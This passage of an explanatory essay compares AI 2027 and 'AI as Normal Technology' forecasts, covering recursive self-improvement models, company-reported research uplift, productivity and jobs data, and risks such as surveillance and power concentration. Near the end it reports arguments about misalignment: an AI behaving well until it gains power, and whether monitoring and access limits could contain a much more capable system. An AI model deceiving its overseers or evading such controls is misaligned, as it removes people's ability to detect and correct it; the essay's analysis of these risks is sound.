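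The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a long pause by companies or governments wouldn't prove them wrong.

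### What both groups agree on

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why a middle ground between the two forecasts is hard to find. Two months later, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Before then, when AI automates one part of a job, people can usually move to another part, and total progress speeds up only somewhat.

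They also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can become that capable only through long interaction with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to make new scientific discoveries on its own. The mathematical results of 2026 already cast doubt on that expectation, although people chose the problems and mathematics doesn't require a laboratory.

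### When AI research sustains its own acceleration

The two forecasts differ most over self-improving AI, which the AI Futures Project calls its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Better systems can do more research, but improvements tend to get harder to find, so the feedback loop speeds up only if the first effect is stronger.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this balance with a reproduction number, a term more familiar from epidemics. If the number is 0.8, each round of improvements leads to another round 0.8 times as large. The process eventually dies out, and all the rounds together, including the first, amount to five times the first improvement. If the number is 1.2, each round is larger than the last. Progress can still be rapid when the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more chips, and the number can rise above 1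 before anyone notices an acceleration.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into parts that researchers can measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. In their basic model, the strength of the feedback is

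*S* = *a* + *b* × *c*

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and AI's ability to help with research stays the same. If the easy ideas go first, *a* is low.
- *b* is the percentage rise in AI capabilities from 1% more efficiency.
- *c* is the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements from 1% more capability.

If the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, AI progress can keep accelerating on its own only when *S* is greater than 1. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, then *S* is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers its growth rate by about 7%, so after ten doublings progress is half as fast as at the start. If *c* is 1.2 instead, *S* is 1.1, and after ten doublings progress is twice as fast.

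Good's intelligence explosion might not follow even if machines did all the research, because progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are far too strong (Thorstad, 2024). He points out that ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

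Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but population is now likely to level off.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on it.

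The semiconductor example also suggests how an AI loop might continue. To offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years, companies had to increase their research effort by about 7% a year. AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than that. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in early 2026 that each leading laboratory's effective workforce, counting AI workers, would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest where research also needs inputs that AI can't multiply, such as slow experiments or scarce chips.

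His target is also more extreme than many current forecasts. An acceleration that lasted three years and then stopped would not be a singularity, but it could still give one company a large lead.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from existing data. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

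The AI Futures Project estimates that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year. Because the gains compound, a year's progress would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 at 9% per point, and by about 8.1 at 15%.

The loop is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, but Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing. Their estimate is also uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. In METR's research note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the same researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

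The loop could also weaken as it runs. AI might write and test code well but lack the judgement to choose promising questions, so human researchers would become the bottleneck. Experiments could use up the available computing power, or good training data could run short. Higher revenue might ease some of these shortages by paying for more chips, but new data centres take time to build.

Even a strong loop might improve only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities needed to improve algorithms from those needed in the wider economy. An AI that was very good at making training cheaper could still be poor at running a hospital. AI research would then accelerate as the new-capabilities view predicts, while the economy would change about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

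### What AI companies report about their research

Much of the evidence about the loop comes from the companies trying to create it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

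Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration. If its staff do code eight times as fast but research as a whole goes less than twice as fast, the speed-up formula applied earlier to Yudkowsky's guesses implies that at least 43% of the work is going no faster than before. The true figure could be lower, because eight times as much code may not contain eight times as much useful work.

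OpenAI has reported a similar rise in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. The chart shows how much OpenAI values the agents, but not how much faster its research has become.

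METR ran a more independent test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of skilled work and cost about $2,500, though it calls this cost estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version from March 2026. Skilled people would gain about 4% for $10,000 at the estimated rate, but the AI models made only small contributions.

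The AI Futures Project, however, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, on tasks with checkable answers. If these results hold up, judgement may be less of a bottleneck than many people expect.

### Productivity and jobs so far

Outside AI companies, people seem to be getting much more done at some stages of their work than at others. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of software development. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

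We would expect this if coding is only one of several things a release needs. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.3, the production function used earlier turns 2.8 times as much coding into 1.3 times the output. The match is partly luck, since the equal weights are arbitrary and 180% is the top of a range. The downloads suggest that the time users have to try new software is a further limit.

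Large companies show a similar gap between use and results. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The effects on employment are concentrated among young people. In an August 2026 update to their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Firms may be giving AI the simple tasks they used to give new recruits. If so, the effect could grow, because people who never get a first job can't become the experienced staff firms still want.

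### Why slow effects fit both forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow economic effects at this stage, but so did *AI 2027*, which holds that AI stays fairly normal until it approaches strong AGI. Slow effects at this stage therefore can't favour either view.

Kokotajlo's figures show why a forecast of fast progress is consistent with a slow start. If coding uplift is 2 in August 2026 and uplift minus one doubles every five months, it was about 1.06 in December 2024 and 1.25 in October 2025. It would reach 5 in June 2027 and 17 in April 2028. At the first two dates, AI would have looked like a moderately useful tool. As Thorstad points out, many things that start growing this way level off early, and the first few figures look much the same whether or not growth levels off.

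Slow adoption also doesn't show that a technology is ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI, and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. Farming took thousands of years to spread and changed almost everything about how people lived. But this argument also weakens forecasts of rapid change, because if institutions determine how fast AI spreads, the date when a system first becomes capable matters less.

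Better evidence would come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If progress sped up while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would support the forecast of a self-sustaining loop years before national statistics could.

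### Danger without a superintelligence

The scale view does not imply that AI is safe. Genewein and colleagues describe a future of "cognitive industrialization" that requires no further advances at the frontier. They conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Costs could fall more slowly, and some work, such as defending against cyberattacks, may always need the newest and most expensive models.

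Cheap AI workers could displace people without being smarter than them. If a system does a bookkeeper's work equally well for $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person $30. Some human computers, people employed to do calculations, could move into planning because the machines that replaced them couldn't do it. If AI can also learn to do the new jobs for $2 an hour, workers will need tasks that machines can't do, or that customers want a person to do.

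Cheap AI workers could also concentrate power. Suppose the government of a country of 50 million people wants to read its citizens' messages, with one official for every thousand people. It has to recruit 50,000 officials, and any of them may refuse, leak the plans or warn a friend. AI systems of ordinary ability could do the reading for a small group of officials, who would not need anyone else's cooperation. A company could similarly replace employees who might object to its plans. Patel's automated firms would give their owners this kind of control even if each AI were only as capable as a good human employee.

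Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests.

A modest acceleration could also increase a leading developer's advantage. At the current rate, a seven-month lead equals about 9 points on Epoch's index. If the leader used its own AI to double its pace for a year while its rival continued as before, the lead would grow to about 24 points, or 19 months of the rival's progress. The rival might close the gap by copying, but the leader could keep its best system for internal use.

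The level of intelligence matters most for the risk of losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In this scenario, AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions and causes a disaster. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never be given important work. A system might also deceive people by behaving well only until it has power, but they treat this as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

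The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and limits on access are useful while AI is near the human level. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable system, and compares relying on them to a spy agency that has excellent computer security but never checks whether its staff are working for the enemy. Large numbers of ordinary systems also pose a risk. If a million copies share a fault, they can all fail on the same day, and an organisation that has dismissed its human staff would have trouble replacing the copies.

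These risks can require opposite policies. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely supervised companies would make it easier to stop a dangerous system from spreading, but would also give those companies more power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject such restrictions and favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand unexpected harm and making AI widely available for defence. The AI Futures Project worries that making AI widely available could release a system nobody can control. In August 2026, it published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of American AI development.

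In their joint statement, the two groups still agreed that developers should disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors should test the most advanced systems, and governments should hire people who understand these systems. They also supported stronger protection for whistleblowers and opposed giving current AI systems independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They agreed that a rapid acceleration in secret would be dangerous, because neither governments nor the public could respond to a change that only one company knew about.
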